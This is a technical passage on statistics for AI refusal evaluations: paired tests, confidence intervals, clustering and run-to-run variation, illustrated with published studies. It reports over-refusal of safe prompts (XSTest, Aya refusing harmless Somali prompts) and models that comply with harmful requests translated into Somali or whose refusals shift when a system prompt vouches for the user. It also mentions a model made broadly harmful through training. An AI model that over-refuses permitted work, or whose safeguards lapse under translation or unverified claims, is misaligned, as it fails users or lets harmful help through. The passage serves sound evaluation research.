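The exact test usually rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the 5% the analyst allows, because discordant pairs can only split in whole numbers. With 18 discordant pairs, a split of 14 to 4 has a p-value of 0.031 and the next split, 13 to 5, has a p-value of 0.096, so an analyst who rejects below 0.05 will wrongly reject a true null hypothesis only 3.1% of the time. With five discordant pairs, the test can never reject at that threshold, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

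The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the running example, that split has a probability of 3,060/262,144, or 0.012, in each direction. Removing half of it from each side gives a p-value of 0.019.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, where the null hypothesis was always true. It calculated the error rates by going through every possible table, so the results contain no simulation noise.

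| Version of the test | Average error rate | Highest error rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |

The exact test's error rate is, on average, less than half of what is permitted, which makes the test worse at detecting real differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, it needed 49 pairs on average, compared with 43 for mid-p. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. They recommend mid-p, or the large-sample test for analysts who can accept small but frequent breaches of the 5% limit. In their tests, mid-p did almost as well as a more complex exact method that takes the concordant pairs into account.

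As they point out, their averages probably overstate the waste in a typical study because the scenarios include many rates close to 0 or 1. But refusal rates are often that extreme, so the exact test may be about as wasteful on safety benchmarks as it is in the table.

The reason to prefer the exact test is that its error rate stays at or below 5% for any number of discordant pairs, whereas the error rate of mid-p can exceed 5% for some numbers. With five discordant pairs, a 5-to-0 split gives a mid-p value of 0.031, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, but a fair coin produces five heads or five tails in five tosses 6.25% of the time. The error rates that Fagerland and colleagues calculated stay below 5% because they average over all the numbers of discordant pairs an evaluation might produce.

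In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave language models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, and counted how often each model rejected the impossible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of 20 impossible beam designs when the text left two assumptions unstated, and 5 of the same 20 when the text stated them. Yang and Wang report an exact p-value of 0.0625, and the mid-p value would be 0.031.

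Mid-p is the better default for refusal rates. An evaluator doesn't choose the number of discordant pairs in advance, so the error rate that matters is the average over that number. The exact test suits decisions that need a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The choice matters less as the number of discordant pairs grows. With 18 pairs, for example, both versions reject at a 14 to 4 split and neither rejects at 13 to 5. Readers can calculate either p-value if the evaluator publishes the two discordant counts.

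### An interval for the difference

The simplest interval for the gap is the paired Wald interval. If A alone refused *f* prompts and B alone refused *g*, it is

(*f* − *g*)/*n* ± *z*√(*f* + *g* − (*f* − *g*)²/*n*)/*n*.

For the running example, the standard error is √(18 − 100/200) / 200, or 2.09 points. The interval is 5 ± 4.1 points, or 0.9 to 9.1.

This interval fails in the same way as the Wald interval for a single rate. If the two systems never disagree, it runs from 0 to 0, which implies certainty that their refusal rates are identical. In *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, Newcombe (1998) calculated the coverage of ten methods at 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. The paired Wald interval's coverage averaged 85.4% and fell almost to zero where discordant pairs were so rare that most evaluations would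 find none.

Newcombe found average coverage of only 78% for intervals derived from the sign test. This method calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for A's share of the discordant pairs (14 of 18) and converts it to a difference in refusal rates, which gives 0.4 to 7.8 points in the running example. The conversion treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed at 18, although another 200 prompts might easily have produced 12 or 25.

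Newcombe's own closed-form method builds on the two Wilson intervals. The gap between A and B would be smaller than it looks if A's true rate were below its observed rate and B's were above. The lower limit therefore combines the distance from A's rate down to its Wilson limit, *d*, with the distance from B's rate up to its limit, *u*:

lower limit = observed gap − √(*d*² − 2*φdu* + *u*²).

Here *φ* (phi) is the correlation between the two systems' refusals. The middle term narrows the interval when the systems tend to refuse the same prompts. The upper limit uses the opposite distances, from A's rate to its upper Wilson limit and from B's rate to its lower Wilson limit.

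The calculation of *φ* starts with the product of the two concordant counts (10 × 172 = 1,720) minus the product of the discordant counts (14 × 4 = 56), which is 1,664. Newcombe then subtracts *n*/2, here 100, as a correction that makes the interval slightly wider. (If this would make a positive number negative, *φ* is 0.) Dividing 1,564 by the square root of 24 × 176 × 14 × 186, the product of the four totals in the table's margins, gives *φ* = 0.47. With *d* = 3.80 points and *u* = 4.41 points, the square root is 4.25 points and the lower limit is just under 0.75. The same steps give an upper limit of 9.6, so the interval is 0.7 to 9.6 points.

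Newcombe found that this interval's coverage averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90.3%. The interval is also sensible when the two systems always agree. If both answer all of 54 prompts, it runs from −6.6 to 6.6 percentage points.

Many evaluators use a paired bootstrap instead. A computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, keeping A's and B's labels for each prompt together. It calculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results, which for the running example is about 1 to 9 points. Resampling A's and B's labels separately would break the pairing and give roughly the wider, unpaired interval. Resamples contain only the kinds of disagreement found in the data, so if the original prompts contain no discordant pairs, every resample has a gap of zero and the interval has zero width. The bootstrap also had poor coverage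 in small paired samples in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

A confidence interval can exclude a difference of zero even when the exact p-value is above 0.05. This happens for the beam designs that Opus 5 rejected 0 and 5 times out of 20, where Newcombe's interval runs from 3.8 to 46.9 points. *Paired contrasts*, the guide to the statistical software package ratesci, applies ten methods to a medical data set of 21 pairs, and all ten intervals also exclude zero. Fagerland and colleagues report an exact p-value of 0.070 for those data and a mid-p value of 0.039. Reporting the mid-p value with Newcombe's interval avoids the contradiction in both cases.

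### Several responses per prompt

The sign test also works when an evaluation collects several responses to each prompt. For each prompt, the analyst records which system refused more often, discards ties, and tests whether the remaining prompts are consistent with a 50% chance of either system refusing more. The prompt remains the unit of analysis, so ten responses to each of 200 prompts give 200 differences, not 2,000. Miller likewise averages the responses to each question before comparing two models.

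But the extended test no longer compares refusal rates. Suppose A and B each respond ten times to 200 prompts. On 20 prompts, A refuses one more time than B. On 4 prompts, B refuses all ten times and A never refuses. They tie on the other 176. The sign test on this 20 to 4 split gives a p-value of 0.0015, which is strong evidence that A refuses more. Yet B has 40 extra refusals from its 4 prompts and A has only 20 from its 20, so over 2,000 responses per system, B's refusal rate is 1 percentage point higher.

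This conflict cannot arise with one response per prompt. Every discordant pair then differs by exactly one refusal, so the system that refuses on most of the discordant prompts also has the higher refusal rate. With ten responses per prompt, the sign test gives a difference of one refusal the same weight as a difference of ten. It then tests which system refuses more on a larger number of prompts, which may not be the system that refuses more often overall.

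The Wilcoxon signed-rank test partly accounts for the size of the differences. It ranks the 24 non-zero differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks for each system. A's 20 differences of one refusal share an average rank of 10.5, for a total of 210, and B's 4 differences of ten refusals share an average rank of 22.5, for a total of 90. The p-value, calculated from all possible assignments of signs, is 0.065, and the test still points towards A refusing more.

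The ranks record only the order of the differences. If B had refused two more times than A, instead of ten, on each of the 4 prompts where it refused more often, the ranks and the p-value would be the same, but A would have the higher refusal rate. The signed-rank test estimates the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average differences for every possible pair of prompts. The pseudomedian equals the mean when the differences are symmetric around their centre, but the differences here are far from symmetric.

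A permutation test can use the mean difference itself. If the two systems behave identically on each prompt, swapping their labels on a prompt changes only the sign of its difference. The test tries all 2²⁴ sign combinations for the 24 non-zero differences and finds how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

| Test | What it compares | System with more refusals | p-value |
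|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Number of prompts on which each system refused more | A | 0.0015 |
| Signed-rank | Pseudomedian of the differences | A | 0.065 |
| Permutation of the mean | Refusal rates | B | 0.42 |

To support a claim about refusal rates, an evaluator needs the permutation test or an interval for the mean difference. The 95% interval calculated from the 200 differences runs from B's rate being 3 percentage points higher to A's being 1 point higher, so either system could have the higher rate. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 4 prompts that B always refused. An evaluator would learn more from reading those prompts than from choosing between tests, because consistently refusing one kind of question may matter more to users than occasionally refusing many kinds.

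Yang and Wang used a permutation test to compare two answer formats. Two models answered each of 40 impossible designs in both formats, giving 80 paired comparisons. Because the two models' results on the same design may be related, Yang and Wang added up the differences for each design and then flipped the signs of these sums. The formats differed in only one of the 80 comparisons, and flipping the sign of that difference doesn't change its size, so the p-value was 1.

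The sign test has a clearer advantage when the labels have an order but no natural scale, such as XSTest's full refusals, partial refusals and answers. Comparing means requires choosing how much a partial refusal counts. Suppose A partly refuses 20 prompts that B answers, and B fully refuses 8 that A answers. A has the higher average refusal score if a partial refusal counts as half a full one, but B does if it counts as a quarter. The sign test uses a 20 to 8 split either way.

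### One set of requests in two languages

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) used these methods on paired prompts. He gave four small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 100 harmful requests in English and the same requests in Somali. Each model responded once to each prompt at temperature 0, with the same English system prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 766 of the 800 responses as refused, complied or unclear. It declined to judge the other 34, so Dahir labelled those himself.

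| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Refused in English only / Somali only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88 to 98) | 93 / 0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68 to 87) | 82 / 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61 to 80) | 73 / 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31 to 50) | 40 / 0 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. The largest exact McNemar p-value, for Gemma, is 2/2⁴⁰, or about two in a trillion, so using mid-p values instead would not change the conclusion that these models produced fewer labelled refusals in Somali.

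Pairing made the comparison less precise for Aya. Four of its five Somali refusals were on requests that it had not refused in English, so refusals in the two languages were negatively correlated. The standard error is 5.0 points with pairing and 4.3 without it. The paired figure is still the right one because it accounts for this correlation.

Llama and Gemma refused all 100 English prompts, so every bootstrap resample also had an English rate of 100%. Dahir noticed this and reported Wilson intervals of 96% to 100% for those two rates. But the intervals for the gaps still come from the bootstrap, so they include no uncertainty about the English rates. For Llama's gap, Newcombe's method gives an interval of 85 to 97 points, while the bootstrap gives 88 to 98. For Gemma's, it gives 30 to 50, almost the same as the bootstrap.

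Most of the Somali responses that were not refusals also failed to answer the prompt, so these gaps do not measure how much more harmful help the models gave in Somali. The judge labelled 91 of Aya's 100 Somali responses unclear, along with 81 of Llama's, 71 of Qwen's and 30 of Gemma's, usually because they were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. It labelled no English response unclear.

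Counting compliance instead of refusal changes the comparison. Llama complied with no harmful requests in English and 12 in Somali, and Gemma complied with none in English and 10 in Somali. In every discordant pair for these two models, the model complied only in Somali, so the exact p-values are 0.0005 and 0.002. Qwen complied with 4 requests in each language. Aya, which had the second-largest refusal gap, complied with 17 in English and only 4 in Somali. Dahir checked the 30 Somali responses labelled as compliance and found only nine coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma.

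Dahir also ran 50 harmless prompts in Somali to check whether the models could use the language. Gemma's responses were on topic 62% of the time, Llama's 6% and Qwen's never. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts, although it had refused only 5% of the harmful ones. Dahir therefore describes the gap as a failure to carry explicit refusals over from English, combined with a general weakness in Somali. The paired test cannot separate the two, because changing a prompt's language changes both.

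## Grouped prompts and repeated responses

The intervals and tests above treat the 200 prompts in the running example as independent. Suppose instead that the evaluator wrote 40 requests and worded each one in five ways. System A refused all five wordings of four requests and four of the five wordings of another, 24 refusals in all. The refusal rate is still 12%, but the evidence for it is closer to 5 refusals in 40 than to 24 in 200.

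Results form a cluster when they tend to agree in this way, as can happen with paraphrases, translations, prompts built from one template and repeated responses to one prompt. An evaluator who records which results belong together can correct for the agreement by calculation. But the evaluator can't calculate the effect of something that stayed the same throughout a run, such as the judge, from that run alone.

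### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, *ρ* (rho), measures how strongly results in the same cluster agree. It is 0 when two results from one cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 when results in a cluster are always identical. For refusals in clusters of equal size, the evaluator can estimate it by counting pairs:

*ρ* = (share of same-cluster pairs with two refusals − *p̂*²) / (*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)).

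The five wordings of each request make 10 pairs, so the 40 requests contain 400 pairs. System A refused both prompts in 46 pairs, or 11.5%. Four requests contributed 10 of these pairs each, and a fifth contributed 6. Independent refusals at a rate of 12% would have produced about 6 such pairs. The correlation between refusals of two wordings of the same request is (0.115 − 0.0144)/0.1056, or 0.95.

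To see what this does to the standard error, take a cluster of *m* results that each have variance *v*. The variance of their sum contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρv* each, which add up to *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Independent results would give *mv*. The ratio of the two is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

The design effect for system A is 1 + 4 × 0.95, or 4.8. Dividing the 200 prompts by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of about 42, the number of independent prompts that would estimate the rate equally well. The Wilson interval for a rate of 12% runs from about 5% to 25% with 42 observations, compared with 8.2% to 17.2% with 200.

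More paraphrases would hardly increase the effective sample size, which approaches the number of requests divided by *ρ* (still 42 here) as the number of wordings grows. Twenty new requests with one wording each would add more information than another thousand paraphrases of the old ones, although paraphrases remain useful for checking whether a system treats the same request consistently.

The correction applies only if the 40 requests represent a wider set. If they are a fixed list, such as the help desk's approved questions, the differences between requests add no uncertainty to the refusal rate.

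### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a standard error that takes the agreement directly from the data, with no separate estimate of *ρ*. Write *sᵢ* for the result on prompt *i* (1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer) and *s̄* for the overall rate. Then

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts in the same cluster, and the standard error is the square root. When two prompts in a cluster are both refusals or both answers, their product is positive and the variance grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error returns.

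A quicker way to do the calculation by hand is to subtract the expected number of refusals (5 × 0.12 = 0.6) from the actual number for each request, square the differences and add them up. For system A, the sum is 4 × 4.4² + 3.4² + 35 × 0.6² = 101.6. Its square root, divided by 200, gives a clustered standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The ordinary standard error is 2.3 points, so clustering increases it by a factor of 2.2, the square root of the design effect.

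The same method works for the gap between two systems if the analyst replaces each result with the difference between A's result and B's. Suppose the 14 prompts that only A refused come from three requests, and the 4 that only B refused come from one. Pairing still removes the variation the two systems share, but their disagreements are clustered by request, so the standard error of the 5-point gap rises from 2.1 to 4.5 points. The 95% interval becomes roughly −4 to 14 points.

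A sign test over requests gives a similar result, with a p-value of 0.625, compared with 0.031 when counting prompts. Three requests favour B and one favours A, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven in 10 of 16 equally likely sequences. Flipping the signs of the request totals (5, 5, 4 and −4), which keeps the size of each disagreement, gives a p-value of 0.375. With only four discordant requests, even a 4 to 0 split would have had a p-value of 0.125, so they could not have produced a significant result.

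If the 18 discordant prompts had instead come from 18 different requests, the original p-value of 0.031 would still be valid. The published two-by-two table would be the same in both cases, so a reader would need to know which prompts belong to which request to choose between 0.031 and 0.625.

### How much clustering matters in practice

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM translates each mathematics problem into several languages. The last column shows the effective sample size, which is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error.

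| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size, partly because it asks about 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H. Results for questions on the same passage also agree more in DROP. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to a benchmark's precision. So is the number of clusters, because grouping questions by passage reduces RACE-H's effective sample size only slightly.

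Repeated runs can cause more inflation. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested strategic reasoning by having four language models play simple games, with 20 trials for each combination of game and settings. Intervals from resampling whole combinations were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals across the four models. If all 20 trials within each combination agreed, the ratio would be about √20, or 4.5, so 20 trials gave little more information than one. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated trials very similar.

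When Zhang and Sarkar pooled the four models, the ratio rose to 7.6. Each combination then had up to 80 trials, which allows a larger ratio. Their figures may overstate the uncertainty for readers who care only about these games and difficulty levels, because resampling treats the combinations as randomly chosen, but the experimenters chose them deliberately.

A large sample can also contain few distinct prompts. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) studied language models that imitate survey respondents. A panel of 500 simulated people contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, because the prompts described each person by just four demographic attributes. Resampling people instead of prompts made the intervals too narrow by a median factor of 2.27. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial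 Recommendation*, a marketing company's audit of which brands chatbots recommend, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) reported some Wilson intervals only one percentage point wide from about 37,000 runs of 215 prompts. They warned that such intervals are too narrow when results cluster within prompts.

None of these studies measured refusals, but XSTest gives an idea of how clustering can affect the uncertainty in a refusal rate. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals of safe prompts, 13 came from one prompt type. Treating the ten types, which have 25 prompts each, as clusters gives a within-type correlation *ρ* of about 0.37 and a design effect of nearly 10, so the 250 prompts provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens from 4%–10% to roughly 2%–23%. An estimate of *ρ* from ten clusters is very rough, and the wider interval suits only claims that extend to new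 types of prompt, such as predictions of over-refusal in general.

### What extra responses buy

Collecting several responses to each prompt reduces one of the two parts of the variance described earlier, the variation between responses to the same prompt. Miller uses the split to work out how many responses are worth collecting. With *K* responses to each of *n* prompts,

variance of the rate = (variance of *p* across prompts + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*) / *n*,

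where *p* is again each prompt's own probability of refusal. More responses shrink only the second term. The variation across prompts is a property of the population they came from, and only more prompts can reduce its effect.

In Miller's example, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance across prompts is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6. Unlimited responses per prompt would therefore remove two-thirds of the total variance. Refusal probabilities on benign prompts are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a capable system answers most such prompts every time. Suppose system A always refuses 20 of the 200 prompts, refuses 8 of them half the time and never refuses the rest. Its expected refusal rate is 12%, its variance across prompts is 0.0956, and its average variance within prompts is 0.01.

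| Responses per prompt | Variance left, evenly spread *p* | Variance left, system A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 50% | 93% |
| 6 | 44% | 92% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 91% |

Ten responses per prompt would lower system A's standard error only from 2.30 to 2.20 percentage points. An analyst who pooled all 2,000 responses and treated them as independent would calculate 0.73 points, about a third of the correct value. Miller points out that the pooled calculation violates the assumption of independent draws. With more responses per prompt, the calculated standard error would keep shrinking while the correct one barely changed.

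The simplest remedy is to average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from the *n* averages. If several prompts paraphrase the same request, the cluster has to be the request, including every response to every wording. Ten responses to each of the 200 prompts would still form only 40 clusters, one per request.

An evaluator can run every prompt twice to find out whether more responses per prompt would help. Two responses to the same prompt get different labels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of prompts whose label changed estimates the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the within-prompt variance. System A's label would change on about 4 of 200 prompts, or 2%, which gives the within-prompt variance of 0.01. Miller's rule is to stop adding responses once the within-prompt variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance across prompts. System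 A already meets this condition at *K* = 1.

Extra responses per prompt help more in a paired comparison than in estimating one system's refusal rate, because pairing cancels part of the variation across prompts but none of the randomness in each system's responses. If refusal probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems, unlimited responses would remove 80% of the variance of the gap, compared with 67% for one system's rate. Extra responses help most when the prompts are a fixed list, because variation across prompts then no longer adds to the variance, and ten responses per prompt cut it by a factor of ten.

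### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between responses, unless the evaluation is meant to describe the system at that temperature. At temperature 0, the system always picks its most likely next piece of text.

His first example uses true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This eliminates the variation between responses to the same question but triples the variance across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one response per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't help. With many responses per question,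 a temperature of 0 is worse, because averaging can remove the variation between responses but not the variation across questions.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also bias the result. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between one-third and 1, the average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at 0. Refusal rates on benign prompts would tend to fall instead. If a system has a 12% chance of refusing each prompt at the normal setting, and the first word of the response determines whether it is a refusal, about one user in eight would get a refusal at that setting, but the system would never refuse at a temperature of 0. Dahir's comparison of English and Somali prompts used a temperature of 0, so its rates may not match what users see at other settings.

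As an alternative for short answers, Miller suggests recording the probability the model assigned to the answer instead of sampling one, which removes the within-question variance without changing the model's behaviour. This rarely works for refusals, because a judge usually has to read the whole response and many developers do not release token probabilities.

### Choosing a method

Several methods account for clusters. The table applies four of them to system A's refusal rate, with the uncorrected Wilson interval for comparison.

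| Method | 95% interval for A |
|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring clusters | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| Average per request, then a t interval | 1.7% to 22.3% |
| Clustered standard error | 2.1% to 21.9% |
| Cluster bootstrap | about 2.5% to 22.5% |
| Wilson at the effective sample size | 5.2% to 25.2% |

Averaging per request and pooling with a clustered standard error give nearly the same result because every request has five wordings. When clusters differ in size, the two methods can estimate different rates. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a language model that became broadly harmful after training on bad advice. Evaluators labelled 27.7% of its 2,100 responses misaligned. Eight of the 83 prompts supplied 150 responses each, and the other 75 supplied 12 each. A pooled rate would give those eight prompts 57% of the weight, while averaging per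 prompt would give them 10%. Nadaf treats the prompt as the unit of inference and reports an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 responses as independent would give a Wilson interval of 25.8% to 29.7%, less than a third as wide.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole requests at random, with replacement, and keeps each request's results together. It needs no formula for the standard error, so it suits complicated statistics such as the difference between two values of Youden's J. For a simple rate or gap, it has little advantage over the clustered standard error.

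In a hierarchical model, each request has its own refusal probability, drawn from a common distribution whose average and spread are estimated from the data. The model can handle responses grouped by paraphrase and paraphrases grouped by request, and it can include many systems. But the results depend on the assumed distribution. Many models use a bell curve on the log-odds scale, which fits poorly when a system refuses nearly all wordings of a few requests and no wordings of the rest. The analyst also has to average over the fitted distribution to get the overall refusal rate, because the rate for a typical request may be close to zero even if the overall rate is 12%.

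For a single refusal rate, the Wilson interval at the effective sample size is clearly better than an interval based on the clustered standard error. If a system refuses either all wordings of a request or none, 200 prompts amount to 40 yes-or-no outcomes. The clustered standard error then gives the Wald interval for 40 observations, with the faults described earlier, while the effective sample size gives the Wilson interval for 40. The intervals in the table differ in the same way. If the system refused 2% of requests, 5 or more refusals in 40 would occur about 0.1% of the time, so a lower limit near 2% is lower than necessary. If it refused 24%, 5 or fewer would occur about 6% of the time, so an upper limit near 22% is too low.

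### Few clusters

All these methods become less reliable when there are few clusters, however many responses each contains. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stop a data analysis when an earlier check shows it would be invalid. Their 97 tasks came from 15 industrial cases, and some results covered only 12. They simulated new sets of cases with sizes and success rates like those observed, then measured how often each 95% interval contained the true value.

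The cluster bootstrap had coverage of 91% with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. An interval based on the clustered standard error and a t-distribution had coverage of 93% to 95%. The t-distribution uses a multiplier of 2.20 for 12 clusters and 2.14 for 15, instead of 1.96, to allow for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from so few clusters. The two methods gave similar intervals in practice. In their reports, agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where they should have stopped or changed course, with an interval of 31% to 61% from the bootstrap and 30% to 64% from the t-distribution.

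Those coverage figures are probably optimistic for rare refusals. Suppose an evaluation has 12 requests, and for each one the system has a 5% chance of refusing every wording and otherwise answers them all. The system would refuse nothing in 54% of such evaluations. Both methods would then give a zero-width interval that misses the true rate of 5%, so their coverage could not exceed 46%. Peng and colleagues had the same problem when agents made all 20 decisions in one category correctly. They reported an exact one-sided lower bound of 86%, which ignores clustering.

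Data with no refusals, or only refusals, contain no information about *ρ*, so the evaluator cannot calculate the effective sample size from them alone. The evaluator can use a correlation estimated from other systems tested on the same prompts, or assume that responses to the same prompt are perfectly correlated and count each prompt once. For the RefusalBench models that refused in all 75 responses to 15 harmful prompts, counting each prompt once lowers the Wilson lower limit from 95.1% to 79.6%. The correct limit lies between these values, so the test cannot establish that a model refuses at least 95% of such prompts without evidence that repeated responses are nearly independent.

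A clustered standard error with a t-distribution is a reasonable default for the gap between two systems when there are at least a few dozen requests and the systems disagree on many of them. Systems A and B disagree on four requests, which is too few to trust any of these methods. The evaluator should publish those four requests with the interval so readers can see what kind of question each system refuses.

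## Uncertainty that a single run cannot show

The evaluator in the running example used one system prompt, one judge and one version of the model for all 200 of system A's responses. With other choices, A's refusal rate might have been 9% or 15% instead of 12%, and the evaluator cannot tell from the 200 labels how likely that is.

A single run holds many conditions fixed, including the system prompt, the judge, the temperature and other decoding settings, the serving software, the model version and the people who wrote the prompts. If changing one of these would change the refusal rate, a within-draw interval is too narrow for a claim that covers such changes. The interval doesn't need widening if the evaluator claims only that A refuses about 12% of such prompts in this configuration, as labelled by this judge.

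### Randomness that the interval already includes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that the label of a single response matched the majority label over 20 responses only 92.4% of the time. He therefore advises evaluators who collect one response per prompt to allow for an error rate of about 8%. For an overall refusal rate on independent prompts, adding this allowance to the Wilson interval would count the same randomness twice.

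The two parts of the variance described earlier, the variation of *p* across prompts and the randomness of responses, add up to the binomial variance *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the average of *p*. The first part is the average of *p*² minus *P*², and the second is *P* minus the average of *p*². The ordinary interval therefore already allows for the chance that a model would respond differently on another try.

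The ordinary interval is too wide for a claim about these exact 200 prompts. In the earlier example, where A refuses 8 prompts half the time and treats the rest consistently, the variance from response randomness averages 0.01 per prompt. The standard error for this fixed list is √(0.01/200), or 0.7 percentage points, while the binomial formula gives 2.3.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points to several benchmarks whose error bars reflect only reruns of the same tasks. Those error bars are too narrow for claims about tasks in general. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard for AI agents, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

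### Variation between draws

Suppose each draw shifts A's refusal rate up or down by an amount that applies to all its prompts, and that these shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of *τ* (tau). The variance of the observed rate is then

variance = *σ*²/*n* + *τ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of a single result, 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056 for system A. (If the prompts form clusters, the first term also needs multiplying by the design effect.) Adding prompts shrinks the first term but not the second, because all the prompts in a draw share the same shift.

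In the table, *τ* is 2 percentage points, and the last column gives the approximate coverage of a 95% interval that ignores *τ*.

| Prompts | Binomial standard error | Full standard error | Ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 0.73 points | 2.1 points | 2.9 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 0.23 points | 2.0 points | 8.8 | 18% |

Adding prompts improves the estimate, but the interval shrinks much faster than the error does. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would still be 2 points, the same as 264 prompts would give if nothing varied between draws.

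Messing found this decline in coverage in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three language models judged 4,676 of these comparisons using five versions of the judging prompt. He treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the true value, then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because each interval narrowed around the average for its own combination rather than the average over all 15.

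### How far a system prompt can move the rate

The main RefusalBench test used one neutral system prompt. To test how much this choice mattered, Weidener and colleagues then ran five of the 19 models on 36 of the 141 prompts with four alternatives: no system prompt, a role as a senior researcher who uses judgement about dangerous applications, an assurance that the user has credentials, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Each percentage below comes from 180 responses, five per prompt. The last column is the standard deviation in percentage points, calculated from the other five columns.

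| Model | Original | None | Researcher | User vouched for | Refuse if in doubt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 15.9 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 38.7 |

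The two Claude models' refusal rates changed least, but both exceeded the upper limits of their original Wilson intervals (98.8% for Opus 4.7 and 85.7% for Sonnet 4.6) when the system prompt vouched for the user. These limits come from Weidener and colleagues' own table, although their text says the rates stayed within the intervals. The pooled rates understate the change on benign prompts because both models refused every prompt in the two riskier categories under every system prompt. On the 12 benign prompts, Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

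Nova Pro's standard deviation is 38.7 points when the "refuse if in doubt" prompt is included and 0.3 points when it is excluded. A model therefore has no single value of *τ*, because *τ* depends on which conditions the evaluator treats as interchangeable. Several neutral wordings of one instruction might be interchangeable. Telling the model to refuse when in doubt is a different product setting, and a company that plans to use it needs the refusal rate under that prompt, not an average over all five prompts.

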